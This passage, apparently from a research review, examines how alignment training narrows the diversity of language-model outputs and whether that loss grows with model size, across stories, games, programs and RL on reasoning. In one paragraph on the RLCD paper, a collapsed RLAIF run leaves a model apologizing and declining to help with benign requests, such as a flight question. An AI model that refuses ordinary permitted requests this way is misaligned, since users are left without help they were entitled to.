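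The result also helps to interpret the survey by Jiang and colleagues, in which repeated answers from the aligned Qwen2.5 72B model were less than half as far apart as those from the aligned 0.5B model. They did not test the base models, but if the 72B base model's answers were at least as far apart as the 0.5B base model's, then the fraction of base diversity left after alignment was less than half as large at 72B as at 0.5B. This assumes that what Springer and colleagues found for one story prompt also holds for Jiang and colleagues' prompts.

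### Possible distortions in the story experiment

The base models may have scored higher partly because they did not always write stories. "Once upon a time" can also open a song lyric or a film review. Smaller base models probably write something other than a story more often, which would raise their scores relative to larger ones. But the scores rose with size, so this is unlikely to explain the trend among the base models.

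The aligned models' measured variety may have declined with size partly because larger models made fewer errors, if the 0.5B and 1B models wrote more incoherent stories than the larger ones. But even if the aligned models' real variety stayed constant, the gap between base and aligned models would still widen as long as the base models became more varied with size.

The difference in prompts is harder to dismiss. In Shypula and colleagues' Llama 3.1 scores, the 70B model lost far more variety than the 8B model when the prompt was a bare request. When the prompt included two examples, the two models lost about the same amount. The widening gap could be specific to bare requests. But Springer and colleagues tried other prompts on the aligned models, including requests for several different stories, and a substantial gap remained.

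The labels have weaknesses too. The labelling model wrote free-form labels, so "forest" and "woods" could count as two locations, and inconsistent labels add entropy even when the stories are alike. Springer and colleagues repeated their labelling with GPT-5.4, but only for two 2.5B models they had trained themselves. The labelling model also comes from the Qwen series, but a bias towards Qwen's style is unlikely to have caused the trend, because the trend also appeared in the Llama models.

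Estimating entropy from a limited number of stories causes an error in the opposite direction. A sample misses some rare labels, so the estimate tends to be too low, usually by the most for the most varied models. With equal numbers of stories per model, entropy would be underestimated most for the large base models, and the true gap between base and aligned models would widen more with size than the measured gap.

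The Llama models also differ in more than size, since the two smallest were distilled and come from the Llama 3.2 release. Qwen2.5 was a single release, so it allows a cleaner comparison across sizes. Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to how closely SFT fits narrow data. But post-training in both families combined SFT with preference tuning, so comparing the released pairs cannot show which stage caused the loss.

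Finally, all the stories came from one opening line that suggests a fairy tale, a genre with stock characters and settings. If the post-training data contained many similar fairy tales, large models could have learned to repeat them without losing as much variety in other kinds of writing.

### Why Qwen2.5 looks flat when the prompts differ

Springer and colleagues found the decline among aligned Qwen2.5 models by comparing repeated answers to one prompt. Guo and colleagues compared stories across prompts, so their finding that semantic diversity stayed level in the same family does not necessarily conflict with it.

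The two kinds of diversity are related by an exact formula. Let $\mu_x$ be the average embedding of a model's answers to prompt $x$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of $\mu_x$ over all prompts. If every single answer has an embedding of length one, then the expected cosine distances satisfy

$$D_{\text{across}}=D_{\text{per-input}}+\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert\mu_x-\bar\mu\rVert^2$$

The last term is the spread between prompts, or how far apart the typical answers to different prompts are. Across-input diversity can therefore stay flat while per-input diversity falls, if the typical answers move further apart.

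This effect was large in Kirk and colleagues' 6.7B OPT model. RLHF cut the model's per-input distance from 0.45 to 0.06 but left its across-input distance at 0.73. By the formula, the spread between prompts therefore rose from 0.28 to 0.67, which means the model's typical summaries of different posts became much less alike.

Something similar may happen as Qwen2.5 models get larger. A small model that often drifts away from the prompt gives varied answers to it, but its typical answers to different prompts will be less distinct. A larger model that follows each prompt closely would vary less within a prompt and more between prompts. Neither study measured both kinds of variation, so this explanation remains untested for Qwen2.5.

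The prompts and the temperature probably add to the difference. Guo and colleagues' prompts gave a subject for each story, whereas "Once upon a time" leaves the whole story open. They also sampled at temperature 0.6, which reduces per-input variety at every size and makes the across-input score depend even more on the prompts.

The choice between embeddings and labels matters less. Jiang and colleagues detected the decline in Qwen2.5 with embeddings, by comparing repeated answers to the same prompt. Labels may still detect a loss that embeddings miss, because renaming the main character changes a label completely but hardly changes an embedding.

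The two kinds of diversity matter to different users. A large model may give varied stories to a teacher who asks for one on each of thirty subjects, but much the same story to thirty pupils who all ask for "a story". Guo and colleagues compared base and tuned versions only at around 7B to 12B parameters, so their results do not show how the diversity gap changes with size.

### The branching factor

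Stories are only one kind of output. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and aligned models on five tasks, using the probabilities of the next token instead of the finished answers. If $H$ is the entropy of a model's whole answer and $N$ is its length in tokens, the branching factor is

$$B=e^{H/N}$$

A model that always had two equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 2, and one with a single possible continuation would have a branching factor of 1.

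The researchers tested Llama 2 at 13B and 70B and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, sampling 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing without banned words, and continuing strings of random tokens. Alignment usually divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer the drop could be much larger, from about 12 to 1.2.

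They then ranked the influence of alignment, model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt. For size, for example, they averaged the branching factor over all the other conditions at each size and took the difference. Alignment had by far the most influence on every task. Size was among the next most important factors for exam questions and news, but for stories the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 mattered more than size.

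A low rank for size does not mean that alignment affects all sizes equally, because averaging over base and aligned models can hide the difference. Suppose the branching factors were as follows:

| | Base | Aligned | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| Large model | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

The average of base and aligned diversity is the same at each size, so by this method size would have no effect, even though the gap between them more than doubles. Springer and colleagues found this kind of pattern: as size grows, base and aligned diversity move in opposite directions.

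Yang and colleagues also report separate figures for two model sizes, using science and technology exam questions at temperature 0.6. The table lists the branching factor and the standard deviation of accuracy across repeated trials with one sampled answer per question. The standard deviation measures how consistent the results are.

| Pair | Branching factor: base to aligned | Standard deviation: base to aligned |
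|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 to 1.31 | 36.4 to 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.31 to 1.28 | 27.8 to 16.4 |

The branching factor fell by 0.04 and 0.03 at the two sizes. These estimates vary by about 0.01, so the drops do not clearly differ. The standard deviation, however, fell by 13 per cent at 8B and by 41 per cent at 70B. At 70B, the base model was 78.0 per cent accurate and the aligned model 78.5 per cent, so the greater consistency did not come from a large improvement in accuracy.

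The two measures can disagree because the branching factor averages over every token of the written reasoning, and most of those tokens have little to do with which answer the model picks. The two pairs also come from different Llama releases, which Yang and colleagues consider a minor difference.

For stories, they measured OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training, at 7B and 13B. SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3 per cent at 7B and 14.9 per cent at 13B. DPO then lowered it by 20.5 per cent at 7B and 25.6 per cent at 13B. The total losses are 54 and 37 per cent if the DPO figures are relative to the SFT model, or 63 and 41 per cent if they are relative to the base model. Either way, the branching factor fell less in the larger model, the opposite of what Springer and colleagues found.

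This comparison covers less than a doubling in size, and the story task had only eleven plots. Most of the narrowing happened during SFT at 7B but during DPO at 13B. Yang and colleagues suggest that both training recipe and size may explain this difference. DPO may simply have had more variety to remove where SFT had removed less, as on Olmo 3's Instruct path.

They also found a large SFT effect in released checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. SFT reduced the branching factor on stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, each lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs preserved more of the SFT model's breadth.

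The branching factor also doesn't measure how many different ideas a model expresses. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 200-token answer effectively has $1.2^{200}$ versions, or about $7\times10^{15}$, and all of them could express the same idea. Yang and colleagues give the example of two equally likely synonyms with nearly identical continuations, which produce a branching factor of 2 but almost no variety of content. They also found that the correlation between branching factor and distinct-n was positive for some models and tasks and negative for others.

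Another of their experiments is relevant to the difference in prompts between base and aligned models. They had the Llama 3 70B base model write most of an answer, but the aligned 8B model supplied a word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. A base model can therefore produce much more predictable text without any change to its weights. The gap measured in a comparison like Springer and colleagues' depends partly on the opening text that the base model receives.

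### Factual answers, human concepts and poems

Qwen3-14B's answers to factual questions are much less varied after alignment. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers from both the base and aligned versions to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base model's answers formed 9.26 clusters on average and the aligned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1.0 per cent of questions with the base model and 28.5 per cent with the aligned one.

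Liu formed these clusters by the share of two-word sequences that answers had in common, so two answers with the same meaning but different wording could land in different clusters. When he tested aligned output on all 790 questions, the answers formed a single cluster for 40 per cent of questions by word overlap and 79 per cent by embeddings. The base model's score of 9.26 out of 10 may therefore reflect varied phrasing more than varied claims. On factual questions, some of the lost variety will also have been wrong answers.

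Liu reports single-cluster rates of 5.5 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0 per cent for Mistral 7B, and concludes that the severity of diversity loss varies by family and scale. The numbers support an effect of family better than an effect of scale, because each of these families appears at only one size. An aligned 8B model from the Tülu 3 recipe had a rate of 0.5 per cent, far below the smaller Llama model's rate.

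Another approach compares a model with a human population. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), Murthy, Ullman and Hu used language models to simulate groups of people, changing the prompt or the temperature to create each individual. One task asked for the colour that best matches a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person in the original human experiment chose twice from 88 colours, according to their later summary, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), so researchers can compare how much people differ from each other with how much each person varies between attempts.

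Random noise can look like a diverse population. If a simulated person disagrees with their own earlier answers as much as with other people's, the population contains no distinct points of view. By the researchers' measure, the human population scored 15.82, and none of the ten open models came close. Aligned models scored about the same as their non-aligned counterparts or lower, except for the Gemma models when the researchers used temperature to create the individuals.

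In a second task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A few non-aligned models reached the human level of diversity on this task. Murthy and colleagues compared some aligned models with instruction-fine-tuned versions, which comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning. They did not test how the loss of diversity changes with model size.

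*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned SmolLM models at 360M and 1.7B parameters. The researchers searched the whole pretraining corpus for the passages most similar to each output and found that instruction tuning made outputs less similar to the corpus. This measure does not capture per-input diversity, because a model that wrote the same novel story every time would still score high.

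A poetry experiment suggests that people may prefer less original text. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) collected four-line poems from the Llama 3.1 70B base model and two aligned versions of it, and had people compare them in pairs. People judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. They preferred an aligned model's poem on three of the four topics.

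Preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. Training on such preferences would probably favour pleasant poems over original ones, although each contest had only 15 poems. West and Potts left out the 8B models because the 70B models were much better at the task.

### Random numbers and games at 8B and 70B

West and Potts compared both sizes on tasks where a good answer has to be unpredictable. They tested the Llama 3.1 base models, Meta's aligned versions, and Tülu 3 versions taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning stage. Meta's and Tülu 3's recipes start from the same base models, so the comparison can show whether the size trend depends on the recipe.

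In the simplest task, each model had to name a random whole number from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 1,500 valid replies. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's versions gave it most of the time. The chi-square statistic, which measured the distance from an even split, was roughly ten or more times as high for the aligned models as for the base models. It was higher at 70B than at 8B for every version, including the base model, so larger base models are not more varied on every task.

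When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the results appeared to reverse at 70B:

| Size | Base | Meta aligned | Tülu SFT | Tülu DPO | Tülu full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.9 | 115.1 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
| 70B | 29.2 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

At 70B, all three Tülu versions have lower chi-square values than the base model, meaning their choices are split more evenly across the numbers. This doesn't show that they are more random, because the aligned models achieved the even split partly by following a predictable rule of avoiding numbers they had already used. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers contain about 3.2 repeats on average. The base models most often produced three repeats, while the aligned models most often produced none.

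The games avoid this problem because the opponent can exploit any predictable choice. In Hide & Seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and a program that could see the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would win 85.7 per cent of the rounds. The win rate is thus a measure of per-input diversity, the chance that the model hides somewhere other than its most likely place. Relative losses follow directly from the published win rates:

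| Version | 8B: rounds won | 8B relative loss | 70B: rounds won | 70B relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | | 75.5% | |
| Meta aligned | 43.5% | 35% | 31.0% | 59% |
| Tülu SFT | 40.9% | 39% | 53.1% | 30% |
| Tülu DPO | 25.0% | 63% | 34.9% | 54% |
| Tülu full | 22.4% | 67% | 33.2% | 56% |

With Meta's post-training, the 70B model lost a much greater share of its unpredictability than the 8B model did. With Tülu's, the 70B model lost a smaller share at every stage, and the full version was less predictable at 70B than at 8B. Both started from the same base models, so the base models alone cannot determine whether a larger model loses a greater or smaller share.

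Rock Paper Scissors shows the same contrast. The opponent played the move that beats the model's most likely one, so the model won or tied only when it played something else. Meta's alignment reduced the share of rounds won or tied by 19 per cent at 8B and 35 per cent at 70B, while the full Tülu recipe reduced it by 26 per cent at 8B and 13 per cent at 70B. After SFT alone, the 70B Tülu model lost slightly fewer rounds than its base model.

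Comparing the Tülu stages also separates the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT at two sizes, which is not possible with the released Qwen and Llama pairs. In Hide & Seek, the loss from preference tuning did not grow with size. DPO removed a further 24 per cent of the base model's win rate at both 8B and 70B, equal to 39 per cent of the SFT model's win rate at 8B and 34 per cent at 70B.

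The experiment is limited because the 70B models ran at 8-bit precision and the 8B models at full precision, and because the opponent estimated the model's choices from the first token only. Choosing among seven hiding places is also much simpler than choosing among stories. Large models could become less predictable at the first task and more repetitive at the second, so the Tülu result does not contradict Springer and colleagues' finding. But it shows that a gap that widens with size under one developer's training recipe can narrow under another's.

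## Training one recipe at several sizes

Researchers can rule out differences between developers' recipes by training base models of several sizes on the same dataset with the same method. If the loss of diversity still varies with size, differences in post-training data or distillation cannot be the cause.

Some settings still have to change with model size. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as networks grow, so researchers tend to tune it separately at each size. The rule for choosing it stays fixed, and that rule can affect diversity.

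### Fine-tuning at 0.6B, 1B and 2.5B

Besides comparing released Qwen and Llama pairs, Springer and colleagues trained three models with the OLMo 2 architecture. They pretrained the models on 12, 20 and 50 billion tokens from the same mixture of web pages, forums, news, books and other text. This was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass through the Tülu 3 SFT dataset, which has 939,344 examples. At each size they tried three learning rates and kept the one whose model best fit held-out examples.

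The table shows the entropy of the models' stories at temperature 1, averaged over the eight attributes used in the study of released pairs.

| Size | Base | After SFT | Diversity gap | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 | 17% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 | 20% |

These runs used only SFT, without preference data or a reward model, so they cannot show how the effect of preference tuning changes with size.

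The 2.5B model lost more diversity than the 0.6B model but less than the 1B model. Springer and colleagues describe the loss as worsening with scale, which fits the difference between the smallest and largest models but not the step from 1B to 2.5B. Unlike the released models, the fine-tuned models did not become steadily less varied with size. The smallest and largest had almost the same entropy after SFT, and the drop from the base model was larger at 2.5B because that base model was more varied.

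The percentages look small because entropy is logarithmic. If the scores are in bits, the unit Springer and colleagues use for their training data, SFT divided the effective number of labels per attribute by 2.6 at 0.6B, 3.6 at 1B and 3.2 at 2.5B, which are losses of 62, 72 and 69 per cent. The sizes rank in the same order on both scales, but the losses look much larger when measured in labels.

Differences of a few tenths in entropy between sizes may not mean much. Springer and colleagues also pretrained a second set of base models on the same mixture with descriptive tags added. The entropy of those models fell from 8.51 at 0.6B to 8.27 at 2.5B, while that of the ordinary base models rose. The larger models were also pretrained on more text, which could account for part of the rise among the ordinary ones. The sizes span only a fourfold range, compared with 144-fold for the released Qwen2.5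 pairs.

The Tülu 3 models that West and Potts tested were trained on the same SFT dataset. After SFT, the 70B model had lost a smaller share of its unpredictability in Hide & Seek than the 8B model. The story and hiding-place tasks are too different to plot their results on one curve, but the loss after training on this dataset did not grow steadily with model size in either experiment.

### Fit, quantity and variety of the data

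Springer and colleagues proposed that models lose variety by fitting narrow data closely. To test this, they varied the training settings, training length and number of examples. Models that fit held-out SFT data better wrote less varied stories. Models trained on more SFT examples also showed less variety, although more data usually makes a model better at its task.

This evidence is correlational, and how closely a model fits its training data cannot be the only influence on diversity. The 2.5B model presumably fitted the data more closely than the 0.6B model, yet their stories were equally varied. A larger model may copy the narrow data more faithfully but start with a broader range of outputs, and these two effects may roughly cancel.

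Springer and colleagues ran a stronger test by directly changing the variety of the training data. They used SimpleStories, a set of two million short stories that GPT-4o mini wrote, each labelled with a topic and a persona (the kind of author the story imitates). They built training sets of about 200,000 stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics (entropies of 2.3, 3.8 and 5.6 bits). Other sets had 8, 12 or 23 personas. They trained 2.5B-parameter models on each set and had a language model label the topics or personas of the stories these models generated.

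With ordinary SFT, the entropy of the output followed the entropy of the training data. Since the number of examples stayed about the same, the narrower range of topics must have caused the narrower output. But Springer and colleagues ran this test only at 2.5B. Their explanation of inverse scaling depends on small models matching narrow data less closely than large ones do. Testing that would require training the smaller models on the same sets.

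### Annotation-anchored training

If SFT narrows output because the model learns which subjects are common in the SFT data, a developer could try to teach it how to answer without teaching it what to write about. In the notation of Springer and colleagues, the aim is

$$P_R^*(y\mid x)=\int R(z\mid x)\,Q^*(y\mid x,z)\,dz$$

where $Q^*$ is again the way the SFT data put a meaning $z$ into words, and $R$ is the mix of meanings that the model learned in pretraining. Their method, annotation-anchored training, tries to keep $R$ by writing the meaning out as text:

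1. Before pretraining, a language model reads each passage of the corpus and writes short tags for it, such as its topic, location or the people in it. The researchers put the tags in front of the passage and train on both, so the model learns to predict tags from the preceding text.
2. For SFT, the same language model tags each example answer. The training text is then the prompt, the tags and the answer.
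3. During SFT, the researchers leave the prompt and the tags out of the loss. The model gets no direct training on which tags are common in the SFT data, only on how to write an answer that suits the tags. In 0.3 per cent of examples they keep the tag names in the loss, though not the values, so that the model retains the format.
4. When a user sends a prompt, the model first generates tags and then an answer that follows them. The researchers delete the tags before measuring diversity.

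In one published example, the model generated a tag for Baghdad and another for a character named Mir Hussein before writing a story about him. The tags vary between samples, and the stories vary with them.

The table compares the results with ordinary SFT. The share of the gap closed is relative to the ordinary base model of the same size.

| Size | Ordinary SFT | Anchored | Share of gap closed | Anchored, but answering without tags |
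|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% | 6.26 |
| 1B | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% | 6.48 |
| 2.5B | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% | 7.01 |

Compared with their own base models, which were pretrained with tags, the anchored models lost 8 per cent of their entropy at 0.6B, 7 per cent at 1B and none at 2.5B. Changing the method was therefore enough to change the size trend on this measure, even with the same SFT examples.

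Most of the benefit disappears when the model answers without generating tags, as the last column shows. Pretraining with tags matters too, since entropy reached only 7.06 when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 1B base model on tagged examples. But they also had to include the tags in the loss to teach the model a format it had never learned, so that test changed two things at once.

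The size of the improvement partly depends on the judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct both wrote the training tags and labelled the stories, so it may have been especially good at detecting the kinds of variety that its own tags introduced. When GPT-5.4 labelled the 2.5B models' stories instead, the anchored model's lead at temperature 1 was 0.71, half the 1.42 measured with Qwen's labels. At temperature 0.9, the lead with GPT-5.4's labels was 1.48. The anchored model therefore led under both judges, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

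Anchoring hardly changed accuracy, with the 2.5B models averaging 62.3 per cent with it and 62.4 per cent without it across nine tests of reasoning and knowledge. The main drawback is the time needed to prepare the data. Tagging the corpus took about three days on a machine with eight GPUs, while pretraining the 2.5B model on the same machine took two. However, a developer could reuse the tags for models of any size.

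It is unknown whether this variety would survive preference tuning. If the reward model gave higher scores to certain subjects, tuning could still lead the language model to generate the corresponding tags more often.

### Preference data from a 7B and a 30B model

For preference tuning, Kirk and colleagues' OPT models and the Tülu 3 models come closest to a fixed recipe trained at several sizes. The largest OPT model lost more per-input diversity than the smaller ones, but in Tülu 3 the diversity loss from DPO did not grow with size.

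*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) aligned LLaMA 7B in both its "7B" and "30B" experiments. Those labels give the size of the model that generated the preference data, so the results don't compare aligned models of different sizes.

Their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), needs no human raters. A base model answers each prompt twice with opposite hints added, such as one to be harmless and then one to be harmful. RLCD labels the first answer as preferred, fits a reward model to the resulting pairs, and then trains LLaMA 7B by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The researchers compared it with RLAIF, in which a language model chooses between two answers to the same prompt.

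One of the RLAIF runs collapsed. In that run, the 30B model chose between answers after reading a few worked examples, all about avoiding harm. In four of the five published replies, the aligned model apologized, said it was unsure how to help and offered to ask questions, even when the user had only mentioned a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta. The prompts had nothing in common, so this is a loss of across-input diversity.

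Without the worked examples, the 30B preference data did not lead to such a collapse. Yang, Klein and colleagues suspect that the collapse happened because the examples focused only on harmlessness. Yet the reward model from the collapsed run agreed with human raters 57 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the run without the examples. They give no diversity score for this comparison, but it suggests that preference data can severely narrow a model's output at a fixed model size, even when the reward model agrees more closely with human raters.

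The experiment also shows a problem with applying such a recipe at several sizes. Developers who use AI feedback often have a model generate and judge its own preference data. If they do this at 7B and at 70B, the same method produces different data at each size, and an effect of the data will look like an effect of size.

### How far larger models move during RLHF

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the size of the model they trained, but measured reward and KL divergence rather than diversity. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.2B and 6B parameters on the same human-written answers, then trained both by reinforcement learning against the same small reward model. A separate 6B reward model stood in for human judgement. It provided the comparisons used to train the small reward model and scored the trained models' answers, so the researchers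 could see when further training stopped bringing real improvement.

The 6B model started with better answers and gained less from training. Both models reached their best true score at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points. But after the same number of training steps, the 6B model had diverged less.

These results show that the effect of using the same recipe at two sizes depends on when training stops. Stopping both models after the same number of steps leaves the larger one closer to its SFT version, while stopping each at its best true score moves both about equally far. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and caution that they may have missed trends.

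KL divergence is also a poor substitute for a diversity score. Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and each of five others 10 per cent of the time, which is equivalent to 4.5 effective answers. Training could make it always give the first answer, or drop that answer and choose evenly among the other five. Either change gives a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, but the first leaves one effective answer and the second leaves five.

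The size of the reward model had a clearer effect. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d)=d\,(g-h\log d)$$

with fitted constants $g$ and $h$. Setting the derivative $g-h\log d-h$ to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{g/h-1}$. Larger reward models had a lower $h$ and practically the same $g$, so training against them could go further before the answers got worse. If $g/h$ rises from 2 to 2.5, for instance, the KL divergence at the peak becomes 2.7 times as large.

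Developers who pair larger language models with larger reward models may train the larger language models further. Any loss of diversity from that extra training would be due to the size of the reward model rather than the language model. An experiment on language model size should use the same reward model for every size, as Gao and colleagues did.

### Entropy loss under checkable rewards

The widest range of sizes trained with one method comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answers and no preferences are involved. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from 0.5B to 32B parameters, including five sizes of Qwen2.5. They skipped SFT, set the KL penalty to zero and used the same learning rate for every model, but the difficulty of the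 training problems differed between model families.

They measured entropy per token on the training prompts. In every run it dropped sharply at first and then declined to near zero. On average, 73 per cent of the loss came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, along with 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy. The relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

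where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Accuracy can therefore rise no higher than $b-a$, the value at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues report that results from small models can predict the accuracy of larger ones.

These final entropies are weak evidence about whether larger models lose more entropy. If every model ends near zero, the relative loss is close to 100 per cent at every size, and the absolute loss depends almost entirely on the base model's entropy. Model size could still affect how fast entropy falls.

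The mathematics suggests how that could happen. The network's raw score for a token determines its probability $\pi$. If a training step changes the raw scores by small amounts $\delta$, then to a first approximation the entropy changes by

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,\,\delta)$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats. Raising the common token's score by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02, and raising the rare token's score by 0.1 increases it by about 0.02. Training reinforces choices that lead to correct answers, so entropy falls fastest when the model's most probable choice is usually right. A larger base model is right more often, so it might lose entropy faster, at least until it solves nearly every problem and has little left to learn.

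Cui and colleagues used the covariance to slow the decline in entropy. One of their methods applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the training software they used, their methods beat the standard algorithm by an average of 2.0 per cent at 7B and 6.4 per cent at 32B. The loss of entropy may therefore limit larger models more, or larger models may have more correct solutions to discover when they keep exploring.

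*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep rising without a loss of entropy. The exponential curve therefore describes runs that did nothing to preserve entropy, and a different recipe may not follow it.

As with the branching factor, a low value per token can still allow many versions of a long answer. This may be one reason the RL-Zero models that Karouzos and colleagues tested kept almost all their diversity of meaning, although the models' scores also covered many tasks of kinds not used in training.

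## Counting only outputs of acceptable quality

Incoherent answers raise raw diversity scores, and they are commoner in base models and small models.

Suppose a small model and a large model each answer a prompt ten times. Five of the small model's answers are incoherent, and each counts as a separate class because no two mean the same thing. Its other five answers are good and fall into two classes. The large model gives ten good answers in three classes. The small model has more classes when all answers are counted (7 to 3), but fewer when only good answers are counted (2 to 3).

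Weighting classes by how often they occur does not solve the problem. If the large model's ten answers split 5, 3 and 2, its effective number of classes is 2.8. If the small model's good answers split 3 and 2, and its five incoherent answers each count as a separate class, its effective number is 6.3. *Tracking Knowledge Diversity in LLM-Generated Responses*, a PyCon DE talk, describes an entropy measure designed to stop incoherent one-off statements from inflating the score. This helps when such statements are rare. Ten incoherent answers among 1,000 would add ten to the count of classes but raise the large model's effective number by only about 7 per cent. When half the answers are incoherent, researchers have to judge quality separately.

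Separate scores for diversity and quality aren't enough to count a model's distinct, acceptable outputs either. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the Llama 3 8B base model's answers, grouped by meaning, formed 3.15 times as many clusters as its aligned version's, while the aligned version's average reward score was 5.95 times as high. These ratios don't show how many of the base model's clusters contained a good answer.

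### Effective diversity in programs and stories

Shypula and colleagues combined quality and diversity in one score, which they call effective semantic diversity. They tested Llama 2 at 7B and 70B and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B. For each base model, they included Meta's aligned version and versions trained with the Tülu recipes so that they could compare SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same base.

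The study's main test used programs because a computer can check them without relying on another language model's judgement. It used 108 competitive programming problems with the goal removed from each, leaving a description of the input, an example and a function to fill in. One task gives the model lists of four real numbers and lets it decide what to compute from them. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

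A program $g$ is valid, written $V(g)=1$, if it runs without error and returns a result on every test input. Its meaning $S(g)$ is the list of results. The score is the number of different meanings among the valid programs, divided by the number of programs $K$:

$$E=\frac{|\{S(g_k): V(g_k)=1\}|}{K}$$

If 20 of 32 programs are valid and those 20 show 12 different behaviours, the score is 12/32, or 0.375. Two programs that return the same results count once, even if their code is entirely different.

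Stories have no such test. For 100 writing prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of sampled pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective distance between two stories is

$$d(g_j,g_k)=V(g_j)\,V(g_k)\,\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(g_j,g_k)\big)$$

where $V$ is now the quality rating. Two very different stories of quality 0.5 have a distance of at most 0.25.

### More valid programs, with more repetition among them

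Shypula and colleagues report that preference tuning lowered raw semantic diversity but raised effective diversity on both tasks. The table gives their effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large.

| Comparison | Programs: raw | Programs: effective | Stories: raw | Stories: effective |
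|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to all aligned versions | −1.53 | 1.34 | −3.60 | 1.50 |
| SFT to preference-tuned | −1.86 | 0.77 | −2.39 | 1.54 |

In programming, the gain over SFT came mainly from reinforcement learning, which had an effect size of 2.49. DPO's effect size was 0.39, which was not statistically significant.

When the researchers compared only the valid programs, those from preference-tuned models duplicated one another's behaviour more often than those from SFT models did, with an effect size of −1.31. Suppose each model writes 32 programs. The SFT model produces 10 valid ones with 9 distinct behaviours, and the preference-tuned model produces 20 with 14. The ratio of distinct behaviours to valid programs falls from 90 to 70 per cent, but the user gets 14 different valid programs instead of 9.

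So differences in output quality do not fully account for the loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also found that correct answers became less diverse at 7B. A user who samples many programs and discards the broken ones may still be better off with the preference-tuned model, because fewer of its attempts fail.

The evidence from stories is less reliable because the published average scores do not match the published effect sizes. Averaged over all three prompt templates and the four pairs of Tülu models that differ only in DPO, the effective score is 16.9 out of 100 both after SFT and after DPO, even though the statistical test shows a large gain from DPO.

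### Larger models under the effective measure

To compare sizes, Shypula and colleagues paired each small model with the large model of the same family, training method and prompt template. Positive numbers in the table mean the large model scored higher, and p-values are in brackets.

| Small to large | Stories: raw | Stories: effective | Programs: raw | Programs: effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
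| All models | −0.20 (0.009) | 0.53 (<0.001) | 0.12 (0.269) | 0.26 (0.017) |
| Base models | −1.21 (0.062) | 3.35 (0.031) | 0.80 (0.031) | 0.56 (0.063) |
| Aligned models | −0.26 (0.055) | 0.42 (0.006) | −0.05 (0.759) | 0.27 (0.070) |

Larger models wrote stories that were slightly more alike, but their effective diversity, which counts only stories of acceptable quality, was higher. The decline in raw diversity with size is statistically significant across all models together, but just misses the usual threshold of p = 0.05 for base models and aligned models separately.

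The base-model comparison contains only six pairs, from two families and three templates, so the test cannot produce a p-value below 0.031. The effect size of 3.35 is also doubtful, because the published averages give an effect size of about 0.9, although the large base model has the higher effective score in all six pairs.

In programming, the larger base models also had higher raw diversity, so any gain in quality with size did not come with less variety. Effective diversity also rose with size overall, but the increase was not significant for base models or aligned models separately.

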